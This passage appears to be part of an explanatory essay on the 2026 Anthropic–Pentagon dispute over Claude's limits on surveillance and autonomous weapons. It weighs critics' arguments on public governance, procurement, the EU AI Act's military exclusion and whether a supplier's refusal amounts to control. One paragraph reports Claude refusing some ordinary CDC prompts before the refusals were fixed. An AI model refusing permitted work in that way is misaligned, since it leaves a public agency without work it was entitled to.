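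In a third version, Claude runs in the command software on the ground. It picks the target vehicle and sends the coordinates to an ordinary drone, which flies there and strikes without anyone confirming the choice. This is probably the more realistic case for a large model, because such a model is hard to fit on a small aircraft. Bondar and Mande fear that the Pentagon's reviewers could miss this case, since the drone only carries out the software's commands. Amodei's wording covers it, because the system as a whole automates both the selection and the attack.

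## The argument that the refusals reveal a failure of public governance

In both examples, Anthropic's terms forbid something that public rules would probably allow. Gabriela Ramos, a former official of UNESCO and the OECD, finds it "deeply troubling" that the stricter limit came from the company. She made this argument in an op-ed for Project Syndicate, which the Jakarta Post printed on 8 April 2026 as *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* (Ramos, 2026).

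Ramos has spent years working on the kind of rules she now says are missing. At UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, she oversaw the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and she worked on the OECD's AI Principles. Neither is legally binding. She now co-chairs a task force on what companies should disclose about inequality.

Her op-ed covers the supply-chain risk designation and Anthropic's lawsuit, but not the injunction of 26 March. She dates the designation to "earlier this month", so she wrote it in March, probably before Judge Lin ruled.

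### Ramos's argument

Her argument has four steps:

1. Anthropic was insisting on "basic ethical limits".
2. A company had to insist on them because the state would not. Anthropic, she writes, is apparently "more concerned about ethical guardrails than the world's most powerful military".
3. When this job falls to private companies, the systems meant to protect the public from dangerous technologies "have clearly failed".
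4. Democracies must therefore build the institutions, laws and capacities that make it unnecessary to rely on companies.

Ramos sets Anthropic's motives aside, and her reasoning works equally well if Amodei only wanted to impress customers.

Ramos traces the failure to governments' desire for investment. International AI summits began as talks on governing the technology, but she thinks they have turned into places to announce data centers. Press coverage of the 2025 Paris summit focused on the money France had attracted. The defining image of the Delhi summit in February 2026 was Prime Minister Narendra Modi surrounded by technology executives, including Amodei. The desire for investment may explain why governments hesitate to regulate AI companies, but not the Pentagon's conduct. Hegseth was willing to drive away a leading American supplier, which a government afraid of losing investment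 would be unlikely to do. Ramos also blames competition between states, which better fits Hegseth's January memorandum.

### Limits that protect only Americans

Calling the weapons limit "basic" overstates how fundamental it is, because Amodei based it mainly on the unreliability of current models. That is an engineering judgment, and better models could change it.

The surveillance limit looks more like a moral principle, but nobody has said exactly what it forbids. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, "mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law. Filming everyone who walks up to the Pentagon's door and matching their faces against images of known terrorists is mass surveillance and is legal, but targeting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants would be "wildly illegal". Ramos wants governments to ban mass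 surveillance but does not define it either, so whoever drafted her law would have to decide whether it banned filming like that at the Pentagon.

Critics outside the United States make a more serious complaint that the limit does not protect them. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam makes the case most fully in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* (2026). The Fourth Amendment does not protect foreigners abroad from American spying, and Section 702 and Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence work, authorize agencies to intercept their communications. Irion argued in 2009 that if the law allows such surveillance, people should assume that agencies carry it out. Edward Snowden's leaks confirmed this in 2013 by revealing PRISM, a program that collected users' data from American internet companies on a large scale. Agencies can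 now use AI to analyze such data far more thoroughly.

If the analyst in the earlier example mapped the lives of everyone in an Indonesian city instead of an American one, Anthropic's limit would no longer apply, because the surveillance would not be domestic. Most of the doubts about its legality under American law would disappear too. Brianna Rosen of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that neither Anthropic's terms nor those of OpenAI's rival agreement with the Pentagon prohibit mass surveillance of foreign nationals.

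According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), the general usage policy for Anthropic's ordinary customers forbids tracking a person's location or communications without consent, whatever that person's nationality. The Pentagon's shorter list of restrictions allowed foreign intelligence analysis, so foreigners lost this protection in the contract where they had the most reason to want it.

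Treating domestic surveillance as a special case is defensible, because a government can arrest, tax and prosecute the people who live under it and can use what it learns about them to stay in power. It usually has less power over people in other countries. This difference justifies a stricter rule at home, but it does not show that surveillance of foreigners needs no rule, least of all where American forces are fighting and the analysis may help to choose targets.

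The United States has joined a treaty that protects privacy, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but it has long maintained that the treaty binds it only within its own borders. Irion wants new, binding multilateral rules on how states use AI, and wants the European Union to demand that its citizens' data get the same safeguards as Americans' data.

Ramos mentions "mass surveillance of Americans" without commenting on the restriction to Americans. That restriction weakens her first premise, because a basic ethical limit should not depend on nationality. But it supports her conclusion, because if even the company she credits with the higher standards protects only its own country's people, companies are a poor substitute for public institutions.

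### The Pentagon's reply that the law already applies

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, had answered the second premise weeks before Ramos published it. He told reporters in February that the country has "a robust set of laws about surveillance" and that the Pentagon has had regulations on autonomy for years. Those regulations cover, for example, what a base may do when a swarm of drones attacks faster than people can react. He said he wanted guardrails too, but "tuned for military applications". The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, dismissed the talk of mass surveillance as a "fake" narrative, according to Common Dreams. On this account, the state already had its own limits and only refused to let a supplier add more.

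In *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026), Cornell law professor Michael Dorf asks why the Pentagon would fight a clause forbidding both uses if the law already forbids them, since the clause would add no new restriction. In *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies*, he argues that mass surveillance may well violate the Fourth Amendment and autonomous weapons may violate customary international law, but that Anthropic still had good reason to want explicit terms.

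The Pentagon's fight doesn't show that it planned to do both things, contrary to what the title of Dorf's first piece suggests. A customer can object to a clause it never intends to breach if the clause lets a supplier argue over every borderline case. The OpenAI deal, which came within hours of the ban, supports this reading. As amended by 2 March, it rules out intentional use of OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts at George Washington University, explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that OpenAI defined its limits by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government interprets, while Anthropic reportedly wanted outright prohibitions that it could enforce itself. The Pentagon was evidently willing to sign a limit on surveillance as long as it could decide what the limit meant.

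Michael's reply is still weak on surveillance. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that the Pentagon does not regard its purchases of Americans' data as mass domestic surveillance. Those purchases are large. In 2020, Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from several consumer apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. So the laws Michael called robust do not cover the practice Amodei complained about. Michael's answer on weapons was better, because Directive 3000.09 requires testing and senior review, although Rosen stresses that the directive is internal policy, not a statute. Ramos's second premise is therefore sound for purchased data but doubtful for weapons.

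### One government's failure or a general one

A company's limit on the use of its product reveals a failure of public governance only if the law should have forbidden that use in the first place. Suppliers routinely restrict their products, as Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out, for instance by ruling out certain countries, certain industries or use by children. Such restrictions are not in themselves signs that public institutions have failed.

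Ramos assumes that public governance has failed. That is disputed for autonomous weapons, because the US government has considered a ban and opposes one. Disagreeing with that decision doesn't show that the institution behind it isn't working. "Failure" better describes the handling of purchased data, because Congress has neither approved nor stopped the practice.

Ramos also generalizes from a single quarrel, much of which was peculiar to one administration. The Trump administration accepted the two restrictions when it awarded the contract in July 2025, but Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 changed that. In June Trump rescinded a 2024 memorandum in which President Joe Biden had set safeguards for AI in national security. Some public rules therefore existed, and a later government removed them. The court also did its job within weeks, when Lin blocked the ban. But her injunction only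 protected Anthropic from punishment. Ramos has in mind protection from surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the injunction did not provide.

Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier come close to the narrower reading in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026). They see a normal disagreement between buyer and seller, in which only the Pentagon's "vindictive threats" were out of place. The Pentagon buys tanks and hand grenades, which have no ethical guardrails, and in their view it may reasonably ask for AI that meets its needs. Anthropic may refuse, and a reputation for principle may be worth more to it than the contract. They call Amodei's stance "primarily posturing" because he knew what sort of customer he was taking on.

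Even so, Sanders and Schneier reach a conclusion similar to Ramos's. If the public finds these military uses unacceptable, they write, it should pass new legal restrictions on them and strengthen the laws that protect companies in government procurement. Their argument assumes only that neither a military nor a business will look after the public interest unprompted. It doesn't claim that Anthropic's limits were ethically basic or that a company cared more than the state did. This makes it harder to refute than Ramos's argument, because it would still hold if Anthropic had drawn its limits badly.

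Most of the evidence for a wider failure comes from outside the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Rosen writes that the gaps "predate this administration and will outlast the present controversy". Her main example is software that suggests targets or supports decisions while a person formally stays in charge. Militaries have already used it in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and she thinks neither law nor policy has dealt properly with the harm to civilians. Anthropic's weapons limit does not cover such software either. Just Security's analysis also criticizes Biden's safeguards for letting agencies decide when to apply them and for relying almost entirely on internal oversight.

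Chatham House sees the failure in international law. Imperfect but binding treaties govern nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research, but AI has no equivalent. The United States and China, which would have to agree on one, have shown little interest. The closest equivalent is the UN talks on autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (Opinio Juris, 2026) describes states preparing to debate draft language again after a decade of these talks.

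Public governance of military AI has general gaps, but the dispute with Anthropic did more to publicize them than to prove them. Rosen, Chatham House and Ramos also disagree about how to close them. Rosen wants statutes and structured oversight in Washington. Chatham House wants treaties but doubts that any will come before a crisis. Ramos starts with government spending, which every government already controls.

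### Procurement as a remedy

Public procurement accounts for roughly 13% of GDP in OECD countries, and Ramos calls it a "powerful lever". Governments could buy only AI that has passed safety tests, keeps data in the country and gives people a way to challenge harmful decisions, so companies that fell short would lose government business.

Her figure is about right. OECD's *Size of public procurement* puts the share at 12.7% of GDP in 2023, slightly below the 13% of 2021. But defense makes up only 9.9% of this spending on average, so military purchases come to a little over 1% of GDP. Health procurement is three times as large, and the influence Ramos describes applies mainly to hospitals, schools and roads.

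A larger difficulty is that a buyer can use procurement to remove safeguards as easily as to add them. The Pentagon removed them through a procurement rule, Hegseth's January memorandum. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) observed that Pentagon contract requirements can become de facto rules and spread beyond military systems. By May the Pentagon had deals with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Tillipman calls this "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for questions like surveillance and lethal targeting. Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, the public has no part in writing them, and remedies usually come long after the contested use.

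Something similar nearly happened in the civilian agencies. In March the General Services Administration, which handles much of their purchasing, drafted a clause that would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Industry objected, and the June version limits the government to the purposes set out in each contract, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. This reverses the relationship Ramos expects, in which public buyers restrain companies.

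Procurement looks more promising when the government wants restraint. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defense technology company, makes this case in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). The law of armed conflict sets standards for an attack but does not specify how engineers should meet them. Engineers decide that early, when they choose training data, tests and means of human control, and changing those choices later is expensive. A defense ministry can intervene early by turning the law into verifiable criteria and rejecting any bid that fails them. It can also give extra credit for systems that are robust or easy to audit, and contractually require the manufacturer to accept a fresh legal review whenever the system changes substantially. If several large buyers did this, manufacturers would have good reason to build everything to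 the same standard.

Allenhöfer presents procurement as a stopgap until binding rules arrive and a useful supplement afterwards. But procurement doesn't help if the buyer objects to the limits, which was the situation Ramos started from.

### The EU AI Act and its military exclusion

Ramos agrees that procurement is not enough and that legislation must follow. Her proposed statutory ban on mass surveillance is directly relevant to the dispute, but her proposal that no country should ever grant an AI system legal personhood is not. Nobody at the Pentagon or Anthropic suggested that Claude should answer for its own acts, and the law of armed conflict already places its duties on people.

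Ramos's model is the European Union's AI Act, which she calls the "most ambitious attempt so far". She wants high-risk AI to face the same scrutiny as medicines and bridges. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and builders must certify their bridges.

The EU AI Act would not have applied to this case. *Article 2* excludes AI systems that a public body or private firm sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", and the Act would not cover an American ministry using a model in America anyway. Even the French or Polish defense ministry could have used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, or to sift its own citizens' data for national security, without breaching the Act, though other European and national laws might have prevented this.

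Recital 24, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, gives two reasons. The first is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU has little authority over it. The second is that international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for the use of lethal force. The second reason is weakened by the lack of a specific rule on autonomous weapons in international law.

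The same model often serves soldiers and civilians, so the recital sorts cases by use:

- If a developer builds a system for the army and the police later adopt it, the Act covers the police use.
- If a company sells one system for both military and civilian purposes, the company must comply with the Act, but the army's own use remains exempt.
- If an army adopts a system built for civilians, the Act does not cover the army's use, even if the army changes nothing.

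Anthropic therefore has duties under the Act for the models it sells in Europe, while a European army using one of them for defense has none. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, discusses how hard it is to separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it covers. For example, a security service that watches a crowd for both foreign agents and rioters is doing both kinds of work.

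The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the law in July 2026 but left the exclusion in place. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Ramos had warned of pressure for a delay.

The journalist James Ball writes in *Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute Reverberates in European Capitals* (2026) that the exclusion is starting to look like an anachronism. Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark told him that separate debates on civilian and military AI make little sense when "it's the same companies". Privacy International's *The Anthropic and US Government conflict is larger than you think* (2026) calls for an end to blanket military and national security exemptions.

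The exclusion prevents the Act from remedying this dispute but is good evidence for Ramos's diagnosis. The governments that passed the world's most demanding AI law deliberately left out the uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over. The Act's method of checking a product before anyone relies on it could still carry over to military AI. The Pentagon's own directive already works roughly this way for weapons.

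### Countries that neither build nor regulate the models

Most governments have neither a leading AI company of their own nor a market large enough to put pressure on one. Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state in the Maldives, describes their position in *What the Anthropic–Pentagon standoff means for the rest of us*. He argues that whether Anthropic keeps its limits matters less to the Maldives than the prospect that the country's public services, finance and communications may come to depend on AI systems under rules that others wrote and can change. He sees no better example elsewhere, because Europe exempts its militaries from its AI rules and the frameworks of Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore largely do the same.

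Ramos advises such countries to invest in small open-source models suited to local languages and needs, and to use access to their markets as leverage. Open-source models would make them less dependent on a foreign supplier, but would not restrain anyone's army, because a supplier can't withhold a model it has already published. Sanders and Schneier note that the Pentagon already runs dozens of open models. Market access gives the EU or India leverage, but hardly any to a country of half a million people. Ramos also recommends India's public digital systems, including its biometric identity scheme, Aadhaar. Aadhaar is an awkward choice in an argument against mass surveillance, since privacy campaigners have fought it in India's courts for years.

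Shareef proposes that small states form a "Digital Non-Aligned coalition". Its Southeast Asian, African and small island members would write shared standards, pool computing power and expertise, and negotiate together on autonomous weapons. A fund modeled on climate finance would help them build or rent AI infrastructure without accepting a partner's conditions. Shareef warns that a treaty the major powers negotiate mainly among themselves "may produce rules, but not legitimacy".

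Olivier Alais, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, is closest to Ramos in tone. Alais calls the standoff evidence of a "vacancy" at the center of global AI governance and writes that rights which depend on an executive's goodwill "are discretions, and discretions can be revoked". While Ramos addresses democracies and their legislatures, Alais starts from universal human rights and asks who protects people whose governments have no part in negotiations between the Pentagon and a company.

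Alais proposes technical standards as an answer. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has catalogued more than 880 AI standards, and any member state can help write new ones. Yet most of the 94 countries with a national AI strategy drew it up with little help from standards bodies. Alais concedes that a standard constrains only those who are required to use it. The proposal would not require the Pentagon to use any.

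Courts might offer such countries more. Tsvetelina van Benthem, an international lawyer at Oxford, told Ball that no practical forum exists for holding the US government to account for an unlawful autonomous weapon. The company that supplied the software is easier to sue because it does business in many countries, whose courts could hear claims that it failed to take due care by developing a system incapable of complying with the law of war. Washington can offer a supplier only limited protection against lawsuits abroad. If such claims succeeded, suppliers would have a financial reason to keep a weapons limit like Anthropic's, whatever the Pentagon's contracts allowed.

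## Who may set limits on a military's use of AI

Ramos blames governments for leaving the limits to a company, but she does not claim that Anthropic had no right to set them. Other critics do make that claim, including some who think the limits are wise. They object to a company making the decision, and their objection would still apply if everyone agreed that Claude is too unreliable for weapons and that the Pentagon should stop buying location data.

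### Gantt's case against "reverse regulation"

David Gantt, a Harvard Law School student, makes this objection in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, an essay that Tech Policy Press published on 24 June 2026. He agrees with both of Anthropic's limits and calls the supply-chain risk designation "a brazen abuse of power", but he concludes that the red lines "are not Anthropic's to draw".

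Technology companies have often regulated themselves while Congress did nothing, and Gantt thinks they have done it badly. In 2023 seven leading AI companies promised the Biden White House to test powerful models before releasing them. By 2025, he writes, most of them had quietly backed away from that promise. Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon were different because the company was restricting its government client. Gantt calls this "reverse regulation", meaning private firms dictating how public institutions may use a critical technology.

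His premise is that such restrictions are public policy. When Anthropic attaches conditions on surveillance and weapons to a defense contract, it decides for almost 350 million Americans what their military may do with AI, a decision Congress could have made instead. He adds that Anthropic's leaders are unelected and have no constitutional mandate, that their values may differ from the public's, and that voters cannot hold them to account for what they demand of the Pentagon.

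Gantt also argues that a contract term can hide the government's own choices. The executive branch could write regulations against AI in autonomous weapons, and voters can judge it if it fails to. He grants that this dispute became a spectacle, but he thinks voters would have learned less about the Trump administration's approach to military AI if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms. He doubts that such limits can be enforced and fears that they relieve pressure on Congress, but his argument about authority would hold even if they worked perfectly.

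Anthropic's leaders are unelected, but the claim about public policy is overstated because Anthropic's terms covered only Claude. The analyst with a city's location data could have run the same job on another company's model without breaking any agreement with Anthropic.

Gantt's comparison with lobbying has a similar weakness. He writes that Exxon pursues its own narrow interests when it lobbies Congress for fracking. Anthropic claims to act for everyone at its own expense, so he thinks it "supplants the democratic process more completely than any lobbyist does". But a successful lobbyist changes a law that binds the whole country, while Anthropic's terms restricted only how one customer used its models, and that customer could leave.

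He is partly right that these choices are hidden. The two restrictions had applied for about a year and a half before newspapers reported a dispute over them. But the public learns no more from an all-lawful-uses clause, which doesn't reveal what the Pentagon then does with the model. The public learned how much the Pentagon wanted these restrictions gone only because Anthropic refused to drop them. Voters can also see that no regulation bans autonomous weapons, whatever a contract contains. Publishing the terms of military AI contracts would meet most of his objection and still let suppliers propose restrictions.

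### The Pentagon's objection to a supplier's veto

Hegseth had used some of the same language four months earlier. In his post of 27 February, he wrote that the president and "the American people alone" would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

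Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that three days before those posts, Hegseth told Amodei he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, or object to individual uses. Soon after Hegseth's January memorandum, Semafor had reported the Pentagon's reasoning that the military decides how to use every other weapon and technology it buys, and should decide how to use AI too.

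The word "veto" suggests that Anthropic could stop an operation. Michael's memorandum made the more specific charge that Anthropic had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence of this beyond the usage policy. Michael later explained in a court declaration that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at the meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines.

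That account, if accurate, is awkward for Anthropic. Commanders can plan around a fixed prohibition, but if the company can lift it by telephone, someone at Anthropic takes part in a decision during an operation, which is close to what Hegseth meant by a veto. Yet the offer also loosened the restriction, because a fixed prohibition would have allowed no exceptions. The Pentagon could have rejected the phone call and kept the fixed rule, but it wanted no restriction at all.

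Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, argued that even fixed terms give a supplier too much say. If a contract forbids the military to target innocent civilians, someone still has to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and Luckey considers these policy decisions for elected leaders. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who wants defense companies to go beyond the law wants a "corporatocracy", in which executives have "de facto control over U.S. foreign policy". In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), he backed the blacklisting and said he would have gone further.

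Someone has to interpret a contract's restrictions, and Anthropic's two phrases are vague, but the supplier does not automatically get the last word. The parties can name someone to settle disputes or leave that to a court. The journalist Jasmine Sun pointed out in jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon* that OpenAI let the Pentagon define the terms. Luckey's argument is a good reason to negotiate over who interprets a restriction, but a weaker reason to forbid restrictions altogether.

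The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a Trump-aligned think tank, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor who can withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology may create an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage". This version of the Pentagon's case depends on how much the military relies on the vendor and does not require Anthropic to be hostile.

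### What Gantt and the Pentagon share

Gantt and Hegseth agree that elected officials, not company executives, should decide how the military uses AI, but they disagree about who failed. Hegseth blames Anthropic for intruding and says the government already had the authority and laws it needed. Gantt blames Congress for its "abject failure" to deal with harmful technologies, and the Pentagon for not writing its own regulations. He argues that Anthropic filled the gap they left.

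Hegseth and Gantt also mean different things by democratic control. Hegseth means control by the president, whom voters chose to command the armed forces, while Gantt means public law, which lawmakers debate openly and which also binds the president. The Constitution supports both to some degree, since it makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. An all-lawful-uses clause preserves Congress's decisions where it has legislated but otherwise leaves the executive branch to limit itself, which Gantt considers the failure.

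Gantt never explains what Anthropic should have done when Hegseth gave it until Friday at five. If it had dropped its restrictions, the Pentagon could have used Claude for both purposes, with no new statute to prevent it. If it had stopped selling to the military, it would have limited the military's use of Claude even more than the restrictions did. His advice that a democracy should not "cede governance to private corporations" is sound for legislators and voters, but a supplier still has to decide what to sell.

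### Refusing to sell and giving orders

Anthropic's defenders reply that refusing to supply something is not the same as governing. The Pentagon has to obey a statute, but it could reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else.

Robert Wiblin (2026), who hosts the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, cites a joke from Twitter that if every refusal is undemocratic, people should do whatever the government wants, even things they think immoral, because otherwise they would be deciding what to do themselves rather than letting the government decide. Wiblin argues that democracy depends on the freedom to decline such work, and that people cannot refuse the state in countries like China and North Korea.

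Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In his view, the reason to want America to win an AI race against China is to protect free societies, and that purpose fails if the American government also destroys companies that refuse to serve it on terms they find morally objectionable. Patel was not neutral, since he had joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

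Luckey blurs the distinction between forbidding a sale and ordering one when he says that he accepts the government's word on whom he "can and cannot sell to". Governments often forbid sales, for instance through export controls. A company that obeys a ban loses a customer, but one that obeys an order to sell takes part in what the buyer does with the product. Congress has allowed orders to sell in some circumstances through the Defense Production Act. Hegseth threatened to use that law but never did, so no court has decided whether the government could use it to remove Claude's restrictions. Anyone who believes that elected leaders may force a company to supply the military should at least want them to follow the procedure Congress wrote.

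The reply has a weak point, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon on its own conditions rather than simply decline to sell. Conditions can shape a customer's behavior more than a refusal does, since officers build their work around a product and then have to work within its limits. The difference is small here because there were only two exclusions and both sides knew them from the start. It would be much larger if there were many conditions, or if the supplier could change them after the military had come to depend on the model.

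Companies also routinely restrict how their products are used. Gantt himself calls such restrictions "legal and commonplace", and objects only when a company uses its leverage to settle "the most fundamental questions of privacy and national security". His objection therefore depends on the importance of the subject, but importance also strengthens the case for letting people refuse. For example, an engineer has better grounds for declining to work on a weapon than on a payroll system.

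CCIA makes the same point on commercial grounds, warning that the D.C. Circuit's ruling undermines companies' freedom to set their own terms. The ruling makes it much riskier for companies to insist on such restrictions, though it does not make the restrictions illegitimate.

### Whether the Pentagon could buy elsewhere

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. This undercuts the accusation he made three days later, because one supplier's refusal does not stop a customer that can get an equivalent product from several other companies.

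Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also told the Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS, that Anthropic's bargaining power was limited because Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to accept all lawful uses. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer said at the D.C. Circuit hearing that the government could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs.

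The alternatives were less ready than Hegseth implied. On the day of the meeting, Axios reported that Claude was the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work. A defense official had told Axios beforehand, "The problem for these guys is they are that good." The six-month phase-out that Trump allowed the Pentagon also suggests that Claude was hard to replace. This gave Anthropic real leverage, but not for long, since by May eight companies had deals for the Pentagon's classified networks.

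### Wiblin on the principle and the punishment

Someone can accept Hegseth's principle and still reject how he acted on it. Wiblin recorded his defense of Anthropic on 25 March, the day before Lin's injunction. He says the government's right to some influence over AI is much easier to defend than the Pentagon's actual behavior. He thinks commentators moved quickly to the general principle partly because "Who should control AI?" is a more interesting question than a military contract dispute.

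Wiblin answers three accusations against Anthropic and its supporters. The investor Marc Andreessen had accused them of hypocrisy because people who used to call for government control of AI were now against it. Wiblin, who is one of those people, replies that supporting public oversight of how companies train powerful models does not commit anyone to supporting every use of government power over AI. He compares this to wanting a fire chief to be able to close streets for public safety but objecting if the chief closes them to collect bribes.

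The accusation of naivety came from Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. He argued that a company building something as powerful as nuclear weapons creates a rival to the state, which no state will tolerate. He concluded that Anthropic had to submit or expect the government to try to destroy it. Wiblin accepts that this may be a good prediction of how powerful governments behave, but denies that it makes their behavior right.

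Wiblin also doubts that Thompson's theory explains this case. A government alarmed by the power of AI companies would have dealt with the whole industry and probably asked Congress for new laws, but the Trump administration punished one company over a contract and gave its rival a deal. Wiblin expected Anthropic to win an injunction, which it did the next day. He hoped for a precedent that would protect the entire industry from economic coercion, but the D.C. Circuit's September ruling has made that much less likely.

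Responding to the charge that Anthropic was undemocratic, Wiblin concedes to Luckey that a military may reasonably want suppliers without moral qualms, and he thinks this could justify ending the contract. Sun likewise wrote that canceling the $200 million agreement would have been "sort of understandable", but that the designation was extreme. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment noted that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Anthropic had warned on 27 February that a designation would set a "dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government".

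The democratic principle counts against Hegseth in one respect. Congress set limits on when a secretary may designate a supplier under section 3252, and Lin held that Hegseth had exceeded them. An official cannot excuse exceeding those limits by appealing to the authority of the elected lawmakers who set them. This argument does not apply to the section 4713 designation, which the D.C. Circuit found lawful.

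Wiblin also cites a poll by YouGov and The Economist in which Americans who wanted AI companies to be able to limit military uses outnumbered those who would let the military use AI without such limits by nearly two to one. "Is it really so democratic to deny the people what they want?" he asks. The poll weakens Gantt's worry that the company's values might differ from the public's, at least on this issue. But it gives voters no control over Anthropic, which could later adopt limits that most people dislike. If the limits are this popular, Congress has a good reason to enact them, as Gantt wants.

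Wiblin also suggests that a far-sighted defense secretary might welcome contractual limits as a guard against a less scrupulous successor. But Hegseth reversed terms that the Pentagon had accepted six months earlier, which shows how easily a successor, or even the same secretary, can ask for new terms. A secretary worried about this would do better to ask Congress for a statute.

Most of this is a reply to the Pentagon and its supporters. Gantt also condemned the designation, so Wiblin's case against it barely affects Gantt's argument. The difference between refusing and governing does count against Gantt, but how much depends on whether the customer has a real choice.

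### When a refusal becomes control

Suppose five companies offer models that draft supply orders equally well, and a Pentagon office uses one of them through a web page. If that company bans a use the office wants, the office can switch to a competitor within days, so the ban limits only how the company's own product is used.

Suppose next that the five companies still compete, but the Pentagon has built one company's model into the software it uses to plan air strikes, and replacing it will take six months of testing. The timing of the restriction then matters a great deal. If it was in the contract from the start, the Pentagon knew the terms when it accepted the dependence. If the supplier adds it during a war, the supplier is exploiting that dependence to get something it could not have obtained at signing. In the real dispute, Anthropic's two restrictions were there from the start and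 the Pentagon asked for the change. Wiblin also reports that the contract prevented Anthropic from suddenly cutting the military off.

A model can obstruct a public body even when nobody intends it to. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. In her August ruling, Lin described how Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and she found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence. But an agency that met such refusals during an epidemic and had no second model would depend on the supplier to fix them, even though the supplier had made no decision about the epidemic.

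If only one company has a model that can guide drones reliably through jamming, and it refuses to supply that model for weapons, it gives the military no orders and takes away nothing the military already had. But while the company's lead lasts, its refusal has much the same effect as a national ban, and voters cannot repeal it. Gantt's description fits this case well. Congress could respond by funding a rival model or passing a law to compel supply, and voters could judge Congress for either decision.

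*Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, published by The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. AI is good at writing code, so it may help to improve itself, and a small lead could then grow until no competitor can catch up. The article considers even an oligopoly an unacceptable concentration of power. Several companies that agreed on the same red line could have the same effect as a monopolist. In 2026, however, most of the Pentagon's suppliers accepted its terms.

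A supplier is most dangerous when it is the military's only one, its model runs inside military systems, and it can switch the model off remotely. Such a company would have "veto power" because it could stop an operation at will. Michael's memorandum portrays Anthropic in roughly this way, but Anthropic could shape or withhold only its next model. The D.C. Circuit majority's concern about that is reasonable when models become outdated within months. However, any supplier that ends a relationship withholds its future products, and a buyer with several suppliers can get a newer model from another.

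Trump's June memorandum already forbids suppliers from shutting down military systems remotely. A government could keep that rule and still accept restrictions that both sides agreed to in advance. The fear of a shutdown in the middle of a war does not justify the all-lawful-uses clause, which removes those restrictions too.

### Altman's question

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised a broader question while answering the public on X the weekend after the ban. According to The Strategist, he called for a debate on whether an elected government or "unelected private companies" should have more power over advanced AI. He sided with the government, and Semafor quotes him as "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they were more powerful than the government. The following Thursday he said it would be "bad for society" if companies stopped working for the government because they disliked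 who was in charge, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?*.

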